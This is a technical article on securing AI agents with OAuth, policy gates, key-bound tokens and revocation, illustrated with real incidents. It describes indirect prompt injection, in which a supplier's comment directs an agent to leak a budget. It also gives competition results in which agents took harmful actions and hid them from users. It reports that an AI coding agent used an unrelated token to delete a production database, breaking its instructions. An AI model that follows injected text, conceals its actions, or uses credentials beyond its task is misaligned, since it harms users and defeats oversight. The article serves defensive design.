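The policy decision point is the part of a system that decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point admits or stops the request accordingly. In a small service, both may be a few lines in the same program. In a larger one, each API sends a query such as "May `outside-agent-17` rename Harbour for Maya?" to a separate policy engine, which returns yes or no.

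The API has to call the engine and enforce its decision. If a developer adds an export function to the API and forgets to call the engine, the company's export policy has no effect. A sensible default is for the API to refuse any operation that has no rule, so that a forgotten check leads to complaints about a blocked operation instead of a data leak.

Ibrahim and Li measured how long a separate engine, OpenFGA, takes to check permissions in synthetic models of a document store and a chat service. The median check took about 2 milliseconds in the smallest test and 6.8 milliseconds in the largest, which had roughly 786,000 recorded relationships. Adding agents, sessions and delegations to the existing permissions raised the median by at most 32%. The average more than doubled in several of the larger tests, so some checks must have been much slower than the median.

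Agents often wait seconds for a model, so a 7-millisecond check adds little delay. But checking Maya's 40 projects one at a time to list them would take about 270 milliseconds at the slowest median. The API should check all 40 in one query where the engine allows it.

Availability is a more serious problem. If the engine stops responding, the gate has to refuse requests, so the whole service fails. The API could reuse recent answers, but an agent might then keep its access for several minutes after an administrator had revoked it.

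A separate engine is worth adding when several services need the same rules, when the rules change more often than the code, or when permissions depend on long chains of groups, folders and delegations. It can also show things that are hard to work out from scattered code, such as which agents can currently open a particular health record. The project company has one main API and a short list of rules, so it doesn't need an engine yet. It should put the decision in a single function that takes the user, client, action and project, and call that function from every operation. If the company later moves the rules to an engine, it will only have to change that function.

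### Six requests at the gate

Each token in this table has a valid signature, comes from the company's authorization server and hasn't expired. Its audience is `api.projects.example` unless the table shows another one.

| Request | Claims present | First failed check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's outside agent marks a Harbour task as done | `sub: user-4821`, `client_id: outside-agent-17`, `scope: projects:read tasks:write` | None | The API updates the task |
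| The outside agent tries to open the redundancy plan | `sub: user-4821`, `client_id: outside-agent-17`, `scope: projects:read tasks:write` | User's permission | 404 |
| The outside agent presents its search token to read Harbour | `sub: user-4821`, `client_id: outside-agent-17`, `aud: search.projects.example`, `scope: projects:read` | Audience | 401 `invalid_token` |
| The nightly reporting agent tries to move Harbour's deadline | `sub: nightly-report`, `client_id: nightly-report`, `scope: projects:read summaries:write` | Scope | 403 `insufficient_scope` |
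| The built-in assistant tries to open Lantern, a project outside its policy | `sub: user-4821`, `client_id: built-in-assistant`, `scope: projects:read projects:edit` | Agent's policy | 403 |
| The built-in assistant tries to archive Harbour without asking Maya | `sub: user-4821`, `client_id: built-in-assistant`, `scope: projects:read projects:archive` | Approval | 403 `approval_required` |

A gate that checked only scopes would have returned the redundancy plan, because the token has `projects:read`.

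The reporting agent is the company's own software and proved its identity with a key, but its token lacks `projects:edit`. Someone should find out why it tried to change a deadline when its job is to write summaries.

Maya can open Lantern herself, so the assistant's refusal may puzzle her. The assistant should tell her that its policy excludes the project, and she can then open Lantern in her browser.

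### When an allowed call returns new authority

All ten checks examine the request, not what the tool returns. Suppose the company adds a tool called `create_display_key`, which returns a key that lets a wall display show a project's progress. The developers put it under `projects:edit`. Maya asks her outside agent to set up a display for Harbour, and the call passes every check. But by default the key can read all 40 of Maya's projects and never expires, so it still works after the agent's token expires at ten o'clock. The key doesn't identify the agent either, so blocking `outside-agent-17` won't disable it.

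*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) addresses this problem. In its main example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment, price, OAuth scope and delivery receipt are all in order, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential. Spending checks can also miss a task that acquires four free workers when it is allowed only one. Similarly, a refund restores the budget but doesn't destroy the credential that the agent bought.

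Cloud providers already handle part of this. Amazon's cloud requires one permission to start a computer and another to attach a particular role to it, and Google's has a similar rule for service accounts. Zhu and Wang want one procedure that works across providers and kinds of resource:

1. **Propose:** The agent asks for a resource, and the system decides whether it may try to get one.
2. **Reserve:** The system sets aside the money or quota.
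3. **Dispatch:** A broker, which is trusted software between the agent and the provider, sends the order.
4. **Quarantine:** The broker receives the resource and withholds it from the agent.
5. **Resolve:** The broker checks with the provider what the resource can actually do.
6. **Activate:** The system makes a new decision, based on those actual powers and on everything else the agent already holds.

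The last step can enforce limits on combinations of actions, such as a policy that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish to the internet, but not both. After activation, the agent receives only a reference to the resource. The broker checks each use again and issues a single-use permit.

Zhu and Wang tested a reference implementation on 60 constructed cases, covering paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. It accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checker gave the same result on every case. A check that looked only at OAuth scopes accepted all 60, because Zhu and Wang built every case to satisfy that check. They say the result isn't a failure rate for OAuth.

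The researchers also ran parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which completed 54 scripted calls to local test servers. They then fed 18 of these calls into a chain that ended in Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. No language model chose any of the calls, and the tests involved no outside provider or production system. The experiments show that the procedure can work as designed, but not how often agents acquire excessive powers or how well the broker would work with a real cloud service.

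Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, assuming that every acquisition and later use goes through the broker. An agent with direct network access could break that condition. They also checked 32 published structures from payment, commerce and agent protocols and from a benchmark for 39 facts that the activation decision needs. In 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations of structure and fact, the fact was unavailable from the structure, so a broker would have to get most of the facts from providers or work them out itself.

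The project company can limit its display key more easily, because it creates the key and can set its powers. The key should allow reading Harbour and nothing else, expire on a date that Maya chooses, and record which user and agent requested it. `create_display_key` also needs its own scope, and Maya needs to approve each call on a screen that shows what the key can open and for how long. The server should send the key straight to the display, so that the key never enters the model's context.

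## When a valid token is stolen or misused

A request can pass all ten checks and still do something Maya never wanted. Suppose a thief copies her outside agent's token and uses it to read her projects, or the agent keeps its token but a stranger uses a comment to persuade it to publish a confidential budget. The project API receives the same valid claims in both cases. The service can stop the thief by requiring proof that the sender is the client that received the token. The misled agent could supply that proof, so the service also has to limit what a correctly identified agent can do.

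### How a stolen token led into Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but the settings of its Google Workspace, the system for staff email and files, appear to have let the employee grant this access.

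The attack took about two months:

1. **February 2026:** Malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer and stole passwords and tokens. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox.
2. **March:** The attacker entered Context.ai's systems on Amazon's cloud and took OAuth tokens belonging to users of the office suite. Context.ai noticed the intrusion, hired the security company CrowdStrike and closed those systems, but didn't yet know about the stolen tokens.
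3. **March:** The attacker used one token to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
4. **March and April:** From there the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems, and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and API keys.
5. **19 April:** Vercel disclosed the breach.

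These dates come from the corrected edition of *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro. The first edition dated the original compromise to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months.

Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody can read its value back. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker decrypted variables that lacked this mark, and the sensitive ones appear to have stayed safe. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, the company also checked the software packages it publishes and found no tampering. It first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of further accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October.

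Several details are less certain:

- **The malware:** Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but the company's statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware. It says only that the attacker "likely" compromised the tokens.
- **The route inside Vercel:** Nobody has published how the attacker got from a Google account into Vercel's systems. The employee's mailbox may have contained other credentials, or the Google login may have opened other services.
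- **The sale:** Someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million, as The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reported. Known members of the group denied involvement, and the seller's claims remain unverified.
- **An earlier warning:** One Vercel customer wrote that OpenAI had alerted him on 10 April to a leaked key that he kept only at Vercel. If he is right, somebody had exposed at least one key nine days before Vercel's announcement.

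Trend Micro also contradicts itself about encryption. It states that Vercel stored ordinary variables unencrypted, but elsewhere reports that Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said all of them were encrypted. Vercel's use of the word "decrypt" supports Rauch's account. Encryption made little difference because the attacker had enough access to make the system decrypt the values.

The damage spread beyond the employee who had clicked "Allow All" to Vercel customers who had no dealings with Context.ai. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects may keep 500 to 1,500 on the platform. Any variable that contains a password or key can give an attacker access to another system.

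Requests to Google's servers would have appeared to come from an application the employee had authorized, using permissions the employee had granted. The attacker didn't need the employee's password, and changing it wouldn't necessarily have stopped the access. The application's client ID became useful only afterwards, when Vercel published it so other organisations could look for the application. Vercel thought the compromise might affect hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations.

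### Binding a token to a key

The stolen token worked because anyone can use a bearer token. A sender-constrained token also requires proof that the caller holds the client's key. The newer of the two main methods is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in *RFC 9449*, an internet standard. For Maya's outside agent it would work like this:

1. The agent's application creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
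2. When it requests a token, it attaches a short signed statement called a DPoP proof. The proof contains the public key, and the application signs it with the private key.
3. The authorization server verifies the signature and records a hash of the public key in the access token.
4. For every API request, the application sends the token with a fresh proof.
5. The API checks that the proof's key matches the hash in the token and that the proof belongs to this request.

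Decoded, the proof for a request to read Harbour might look like this, with some values shortened:

```text
header
  typ   dpop+jwt
  alg   ES256
  jwk   (the application's public key)

body
  jti   f3a91c
  htm   GET
  htu   api.projects.example/projects/harbour
  iat   1791191400
  ath   (hash of the access token)
```

`jti` is a unique identifier, which lets the API reject a proof it has already seen. `htm` and `htu` give the request's method and address, `iat` gives the time, and `ath` ties the proof to one access token. The gate therefore needs another check for key-bound tokens, immediately after it checks the expiry time:

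```text
if the token contains a key hash:
    the request carries exactly one proof, with a valid signature
    the proof's key matches the hash in the token
    htm and htu match this request
    iat is recent and jti is new
    ath matches this access token
    otherwise: 401
```

The API must also refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof. Otherwise a thief could use the token as an ordinary bearer token.

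A key-bound token copied from a log is useless without its key. Key binding also protects tokens that a server receives from its callers. If an attacker breaks into the company's search server, the proofs that came with those tokens are addressed to that server, and the attacker can't sign new proofs for the project API. Audience checks should already stop this attack, but Fett and colleagues consider key-bound tokens more robust and say that many deployments have found audience restriction "prohibitively cumbersome". The project service can use both, so that a mistake in one check doesn't expose every project.

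In the older method, mutual TLS, the authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token, and the API compares it with the certificate on each connection. This suits the nightly reporting agent, which runs on the company's servers and may already have a certificate from its workload identity. DPoP proofs are sent in an ordinary header and pass through proxies more easily, so they suit Maya's desktop agent better. For a public client like hers, the authorization server must also bind any refresh token to the DPoP key.

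### When the key doesn't help

The subtitle of WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) says that sender-constrained tokens make theft "a non-event". That is fair only if the attacker can't also reach the key, as when a token is accidentally written to a log.

At Context.ai, the attacker entered the systems that held users' tokens. If those tokens had been key-bound and Google had checked the proofs, the protection would have depended on where Context.ai kept the private keys. If it had kept them in files beside the tokens, the attacker would have copied both. If it had kept them in a hardware module that signs proofs but never releases a key, the attacker might still have used the module to sign proofs while inside the network. But that access would have ended when Context.ai closed its systems in March, whereas a stolen bearer token could go on working from anywhere.

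Neither company has said whether the attacker took an access token or a refresh token. A refresh token seems more likely, because access tokens usually expire quickly. When an application runs on a company's own servers, its refresh tokens normally work only with its client secret, so the attacker may have taken that too. Storing the secret next to the tokens is a familiar weakness, because the secret then gives little extra protection once somebody breaks in.

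Fett and colleagues discuss a similar problem with malicious code in a web application. Even if the browser refuses to export the private key, the code can have the browser sign proofs and make requests through the application. They think keeping such code out is most likely the only feasible defence at this level. The code can also prepare proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker along with the token. An API can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the server.

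DPoP doesn't authenticate the client either. A malicious program that copies the outside agent's client ID can create its own keys and receive a token bound to them. In the ConsentFix attacks on Microsoft's customers, the attackers redeemed the authorization codes themselves, so they could have supplied their own key and received a token that only they could use.

Another option is to keep reusable credentials away from the agent. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) describes the company's Token Vault, which stores the refresh token and gives the agent a short-lived access token for each operation. A thief who breaks into the agent then gets only the token in its memory. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a stricter system called SUDP, in which a "custodian" holds the credentials. The user approves a standardised description of an operation and the custodian carries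 it out, so the agent never receives a service token that it could lose or misuse.

Both designs concentrate risk, because whoever breaks into the vault or the custodian may reach many users' accounts. Both also depend on the rules the vault or custodian uses to approve requests. If Token Vault's policy lets Maya's agent add comments, a misled agent can request a token and post a harmful comment.

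### When hostile text directs the right agent

Suppose a supplier has guest access only to Harbour. Maya's outside agent has only `projects:read` and `tasks:write`. She asks it to summarise Harbour's open tasks. The supplier has left a comment, disguised as a note to the agent, with instructions to copy the budget from Lantern, another of Maya's projects, into the Harbour discussion for reference. If the model follows the instructions, the agent reads Lantern and posts the budget where the supplier can see it.

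Maya is allowed to open Lantern, her agent is allowed to read it for her, and `tasks:write` covers comments. The token is genuine, the right agent holds it, and a DPoP proof would verify. But the supplier has used the agent's authority to get a document that the service would never have shown him, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The agent lacks the scope to delete a project, but it could disclose the document by combining two ordinary permissions that it needs for its daily work.

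Sharma and colleagues attribute this weakness to authority belonging to the intermediary instead of to each operation. Ordinary scopes don't fix values such as the recipient, so a misled agent's request can pass. That follows from how scopes work, but researchers need experiments to find out how often attackers can mislead a model.

### What a public hacking competition found

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public test. The security company Gray Swan AI invited the public to attack AI agents in a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

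The organisers built 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final reply to the user hid what had happened. Software checked the actions, and a language model judged the replies.

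In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. An assistant that manages email could well have permission to mark messages as read, so the action would pass a scope check. Dziemian and colleagues weren't testing OAuth, but their results are relevant to a service that relies on scopes because they chose harmful actions related to the work the agent was already doing.

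The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents using business tools | 4.82% of attempts succeeded |
| Agents operating a computer | 3.13% |
| Agents writing code | 2.51% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack beat Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 of 37 |
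| Scenarios in which at least one attack beat Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 of 37 |

(The main results leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round.)

Attackers can try more than once, so a service whose agents read thousands of comments a day can't treat a 0.5% success rate as a guarantee of safety. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a good attack can be reused and a poor one may never work.

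But the participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could see the conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it. For these reasons Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though the competition didn't test attackers who adapt over several turns. Skilled participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so small differences between models may mean little. Some of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whose models were in the competition, but the participants saw every model under a random name.

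The models date from 2025, and most ran without the reasoning step that many products now use. Newer models may resist attacks better. When the researchers retried 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One customer's resistant model therefore doesn't protect a service if other customers use weaker ones.

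The project service can't rely on Maya to report a hijacked agent, because the agent's summary may look normal. The service has to stop the harmful request itself or find it in its own records.

### Limits for an agent that may be misled

One defence is to track where information comes from. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a document can supply facts without authority to approve an action. If Maya asks her agent to send a report to the finance director, a trusted staff directory can supply the address. An instruction in a comment to copy in the supplier can't authorize another recipient, even though the directory entry and the comment are both in the same model's context.

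Information-flow control turns this distinction into rules. Software outside the model labels each piece of data with its source and restricts where the data may go. If the Lantern budget were labelled as restricted to people who may open Lantern, the software wouldn't let the agent post it in a discussion that the supplier can read. Another system, ToolFence, checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from. Such defences don't require the model to recognise an attack, but somebody has to assign accurate labels, and the labels have to stay attached when the model rewrites or summarises the text.

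The project company can build labels into its own assistant, but it can't inspect Maya's outside agent, whose maker may not use labels at all. The API can still detect when an agent tries to post text where an outsider will read it. The service could hold any comment that an agent writes in a project with guests until Maya reads and approves the exact text. She would approve perhaps a few comments a day, and the agent could still post freely in projects that only colleagues can open. This wouldn't stop every leak, since Maya might approve a comment without noticing Lantern's budget in it, but the supplier would no longer get the budget automatically.

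PAuth, the research system that checks calls against the user's task, would also flag the comment, because Maya asked only for a summary. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could replay a call the user had authorized in another session, and they leave it to each server to keep its sessions separate.

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can also misuse a token without any attacker. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

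By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used the token to send a single deletion command to Railway's API.

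The volume turned out to hold the production database. Railway also stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. It took nine seconds. PocketOS had to restore a backup that was three months old, and on Saturday morning its customers had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars.

When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its instructions against destructive actions. This account, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the event. We learn more from the commands and the token's permissions.

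Railway, the provider, confirmed in *Undoable deletes* (2026) that an agent deleted a production database with a "long-lived account-scoped token" from a developer's machine. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The company has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. It also planned to reconsider how finely customers can limit their tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

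Crane and Railway both confirmed within days that the data had been recovered, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane's post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, therefore makes the loss look worse than it turned out to be.

Crane also overstates one criticism when he writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critical article about his account, explains that Railway offered a few levels of access, the narrowest of which covered a single environment. But a token at that level could do anything within its environment, so one that Crane made to change domains in production could still have deleted the production volume. He was right that Railway had no permission limited to changing domains, but his critics are right that he shouldn't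 have left a token this powerful where an agent could find it.

The case involves both kinds of failure. The agent used a token meant for another program, much as a thief would, but it was trying to finish a job for its user. Binding the token to a key in protected storage might have stopped the command. But a coding agent that can run commands could probably have run Railway's own command-line program, which would have signed the request for it.

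Several ordinary measures would have helped more. A token limited to domains couldn't have deleted a volume, and a delay would have made the deletion reversible. Crane also asks for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name wouldn't be enough, because the agent could do that too, so approval has to come through another channel, like the single-use approvals at the project service's gate.

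Auth0 suggests that PocketOS lacked a way to suspend the agent's access for ten minutes while somebody investigated. Suspension would help in a slower incident, but nobody could have noticed and reacted within nine seconds. The project service should therefore follow Railway and keep every deleted project for at least 48 hours, even if Maya approved the deletion. The delay protects her from her own mistakes as well as her agent's, and the agent shouldn't be able to shorten it or empty the store of deleted projects.

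### How the kinds of credential compare

Auth0 argues that delegated credentials and service accounts tend to fail in opposite ways. A delegated credential can give the agent the user's authority in every later conversation, regardless of what the user wants at the time. A service account, the agent's own credential, often has broad and permanent access, and its log entries don't show whose request caused an action. Auth0 sells products that address both problems, and careful use of scopes and agent policies already limits the first, but the comparison is still a good guide to where each credential needs the most protection.

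A first-party credential is also either delegated or the agent's own, so the last column of this table lists only the risks that first-party status adds:

| Weakness | Delegated credential | Agent's own credential | First-party credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft** | The thief can use the access that a user granted. **Defence:** bind access and refresh tokens to a key in protected storage. | The thief gets access to many people's data, and no user is there to notice. **Defence:** use a short-lived workload credential with a key that stays on the company's platform. | The thief may get internal scopes that outside clients can't have. **Defence:** issue those scopes only to key-bound clients on the company's own servers. |
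| **Hostile instructions** | A stranger's text can turn the user's access against her. **Defence:** require approval before the agent shares data with outsiders or does lasting damage. | The agent reads text from many people, and nobody watches it work. **Defence:** fix its actions and the places it can send output in advance. | Staff may exempt the company's assistant from checks because they trust its code. **Defence:** apply the same approval rules as for outside agents. |
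| **Excessive permission** | The user may grant more than the task needs. **Defence:** use scopes or authorization details that name the action and project, plus an agent policy. | Staff widen its access whenever a job fails. **Defence:** give each job its own credential and review every added permission. | With no consent screen, users don't see how much the client can do. **Defence:** set a separate ceiling for each client ID and check every request. |
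| **False identity** | A malicious program can copy a public client's ID and ask the user to consent. **Defence:** show the maker's domain and the callback address, and limit what public clients can request. | Anyone who finds a shared secret can pose as the agent. **Defence:** replace the secret with signed assertions or workload identity. | An impostor benefits from the company's name and pre-approved consent, as in ConsentFix. **Defence:** require proof of identity for the first-party level, and let customers restrict who uses powerful clients. |

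## Revoking access, keeping records and testing the gate

Suppose the authorization server issues a one-hour access token to Maya's outside agent at 09:00, and a thief copies it immediately. At 09:05, someone at the project company notices strange traffic and revokes the agent's access. How the project API checks tokens determines whether the thief loses access then or can keep using the token until it expires at 10:00.

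### What revocation reaches

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way for a client to cancel a token it no longer needs. The client sends the token to a dedicated address at the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to that client and then cancels it. Servers must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but support for cancelling access tokens is only recommended.

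Cancelling the refresh token stops the agent from renewing its access. If the server can also cancel access tokens, it should cancel all those that came from the same grant, which is the approval Maya gave. If a client sends only its access token to be cancelled, the server can choose whether to cancel the refresh token too, so a client that wants to end its access completely should send the refresh token.

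Neither step affects an API that validates signed tokens locally. The authorization server marks the token as revoked in its own database, but the API doesn't query that database. It accepts the request because the token's signature is valid and its expiry time hasn't passed.

The project service also needs ways to revoke access without the client's help. Maya should have a page where she can withdraw a grant, and administrators should be able to cancel every grant that belongs to one user or one client. Adding a client to the gate's block list takes effect at the next request, but blocking `outside-agent-17` would cut off every customer who uses that agent. For a single stolen token, the company could send the API a list of cancelled token IDs. The list would stay short because the API can drop each entry when the token expires.

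### 33,000 requests or 300

Suppose the thief sends 10 requests a second. If the API checks tokens locally, the stolen token keeps working for 55 minutes after the revocation. The alternative is token introspection, in which the API asks the authorization server whether a token is still active. If the API remembers each answer for 30 seconds, the thief has at most 30 seconds left:

```text
checked locally                      55 min × 60 s × 10 = 33,000 requests
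introspection with a 30-second cache         30 s × 10 =    300 requests
```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a query about a token and the reply, which can include the token's user, client, scopes and expiry time. Introspection works with tokens that are random strings and with signed tokens.

Querying the authorization server delays requests and makes the API depend on that server. If each query takes 20 milliseconds, an API without a cache adds that delay to every request, and one busy agent causes 36,000 queries an hour. With the 30-second cache, the same agent causes 120. If the server goes down, the API must either refuse all requests or rely on old answers, as when a policy engine fails. An API that checks tokens locally could keep serving agents until their tokens expired.

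Introspection also hides the reason for a refusal. Richer advises the server to reply only that a token is inactive, not whether it expired or was revoked. Anyone investigating a refusal will therefore need the authorization server's log.

Short token lifetimes are a simpler way to limit the damage. If the access token lasted five minutes, the thief's copy would have expired by 09:05. A thief who had also stolen a usable refresh token could renew the access token just before the revocation and make up to 3,000 more requests. The API still doesn't have to query the issuer on each call, but the agent has to renew its token 12 times an hour.

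All these figures leave out the requests made before anybody noticed the theft. In this example there were 3,000, because detection took only five minutes, which is very fast. A thief with a refresh token who went unnoticed for a day could make 864,000 requests, and it would then hardly matter whether 33,000 or 300 more followed.

South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, to cap the damage if revocation is late. In this example, a limit of 200 requests would stop the agent before the 30-second cache expires. But the API needs a shared count that all its servers can update, and a busy agent will often need new credentials. The number of requests is also a crude measure of harm, because a single request can delete a project.

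In the project service, five-minute tokens checked locally are enough for reading and routine edits. Before archiving or deleting a project or changing its members, the API should query the authorization server rather than use a cached answer.

### Sending the news to other services

Introspection works between an API and its own authorization server. If Maya's employer suspends her account, the project service needs another way to find out. The Shared Signals Framework lets one organisation send security events to another. Its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as the end of a session or a change in a credential. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, include "robotic users" among the parties it covers. A shortened event from Maya's employer might look like this:

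```json
{
  "iss": "login.employer.example",
  "aud": "projects.example",
  "iat": 1791191102,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "login.employer.example",
      "sub": "employee-0093"
    }
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1791191100 }
  }
}
```

The employer ended the session at 09:05 and created the message two seconds later. In one of CAEP's sample messages, the gap is 168 seconds. The sample is only an illustration, but at 10 requests a second, a gap that long would allow 1,680 more requests before the message was sent.

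This event names only the user, so it applies to all of Maya's sessions. If the employer wants to stop one agent and let her keep working, the event has to identify that agent's session. The project service also has to decide which OAuth grants belong to a session, because an agent's grant can outlast the browser session in which Maya approved it.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both specifications as final in September 2025 and named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Products may still support different events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for three event types but doesn't require support for every use case. The profile isn't final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on 15 September to revise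 it and restart the review.

South describes token formats that make revocation harder because they let an agent create a narrower copy of its token without contacting the issuer. The agent can pass such copies to other agents, and the issuer may not know they exist. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved.

### Removing the agent's account

Many companies use SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) to create, update and remove staff accounts in the services they use. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for agents, with a name, a unique identifier, an optional list of owners and a field called `active`.

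An administrator can set `active` to false, but the draft leaves the effect up to each service and doesn't cover tokens that the agent already holds. One service might cancel those tokens at once, while another might only hide the agent from a list. When `active` is set to false, the project service should block the agent at the gate, refuse it new tokens and cancel its refresh tokens.

South argues that a compromised agent needs full removal, because a registration that survives revocation can be used to regain access. Suspension is still a useful first step, since administrators can reverse it if the alarm was false.

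SCIM for agents is not yet a standard. An earlier proposal, Abbey and Cohen's *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (2025), has expired. Kushwaha's *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (2026) would add more detailed lifecycle states and a period during which an agent may operate. An end date would help with temporary agents, which people often forget to remove.

| Method | When access ends | Main weakness |
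|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | When the current access token expires, if the client can't renew it | A stolen token works until then |
| Introspection | When the API's cached answer runs out | The API depends on the authorization server |
| Shared signals | When the receiving service acts on the message | Both organisations must support the same events |
| SCIM removal | When the service applies the change | Existing tokens may survive |

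### What to cancel in three common cases

**An employee leaves.** If Maya's employer only disables her login, her outside agent may still be working the following week, because it renews its token at the project service without going through the employer's login page. The employer should also close her project account, and the project service should cancel every grant in her name, including those for agents the employer never knew about. The service should also cancel her API keys and any keys agents created for her, such as the one for the wall display. If it holds a token for her calendar at another company, it should revoke that token there. Agents she was responsible for need a new owner, or her employer may lose a report that other people rely on.

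**An agent is retired.** Suppose the company no longer needs its nightly reporting agent. Cancelling the agent's token at noon achieves little if the scheduler starts it again at two in the morning, because the agent will authenticate and get a new one. The order should be:

1. Stop the schedule and any running copies.
2. Disable the client ID and remove the rule that gives the agent its workload credential.
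3. Cancel its remaining tokens and any keys it created.
4. Transfer or delete its stored data, then remove its account and permissions.

The company should keep the agent's log entries and never give its identifier to another agent.

**If an agent's supplier is breached**, the project service should block all the supplier's client IDs at the gate and cancel every grant issued to them, not just those of customers who complain. It shouldn't wait for proof that tokens were stolen, since Context.ai shut down its breached systems before it knew about its stolen tokens. The supplier then has to replace its secrets and keys, and users have to consent again, before the agent can reconnect.

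Revoking a stolen token doesn't undo what the thief has already done. If the thief used an agent to add an outsider to a project, that person still has access after the token is revoked. Staff need to search the log for new members, new keys and the documents the thief read, then check those documents for passwords.

### Grants that nobody remembers

Lodderstedt and colleagues expect a client to cancel its tokens when the user logs out or uninstalls it. But the client may not get the chance if Maya simply deletes the program's folder from her laptop, or if the agent's maker goes out of business. The authorization server then has an unused grant that a thief could still exploit.

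The service should record when each client last used each grant. It could cancel grants after 60 days without use and show Maya the rest, with the maker's domain, the scopes and the date of last use. An agent that runs once a quarter would need a longer period. A forgotten agent that checks for updates every hour will still appear to be in use, so grants should also have a fixed end date, after which the user has to approve them again.

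Administrators need to search these records by user, client and supplier. If they can search only by user, finding every customer affected by a supplier's breach could take days.

### A log that names more than Maya

Suppose Lantern's confidential budget appears in a Harbour comment, where an outside supplier can read it. A basic log might contain only this:

```text
09:12:44  user-4821  add_comment  harbour  allowed
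```

This entry makes it look as if Maya leaked the budget. South warns that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them.

A more useful entry would be:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:12:44Z",
  "user": "user-4821",
  "agent": "task-agent",
  "client": "outside-agent-17",
  "token_id": "c07e5b",
  "scopes": ["projects:read", "tasks:write"],
  "action": "add_comment",
  "object": "harbour",
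  "decision": "allowed",
  "reason": "all_checks_passed",
  "approval": "approval-3316"
}
```

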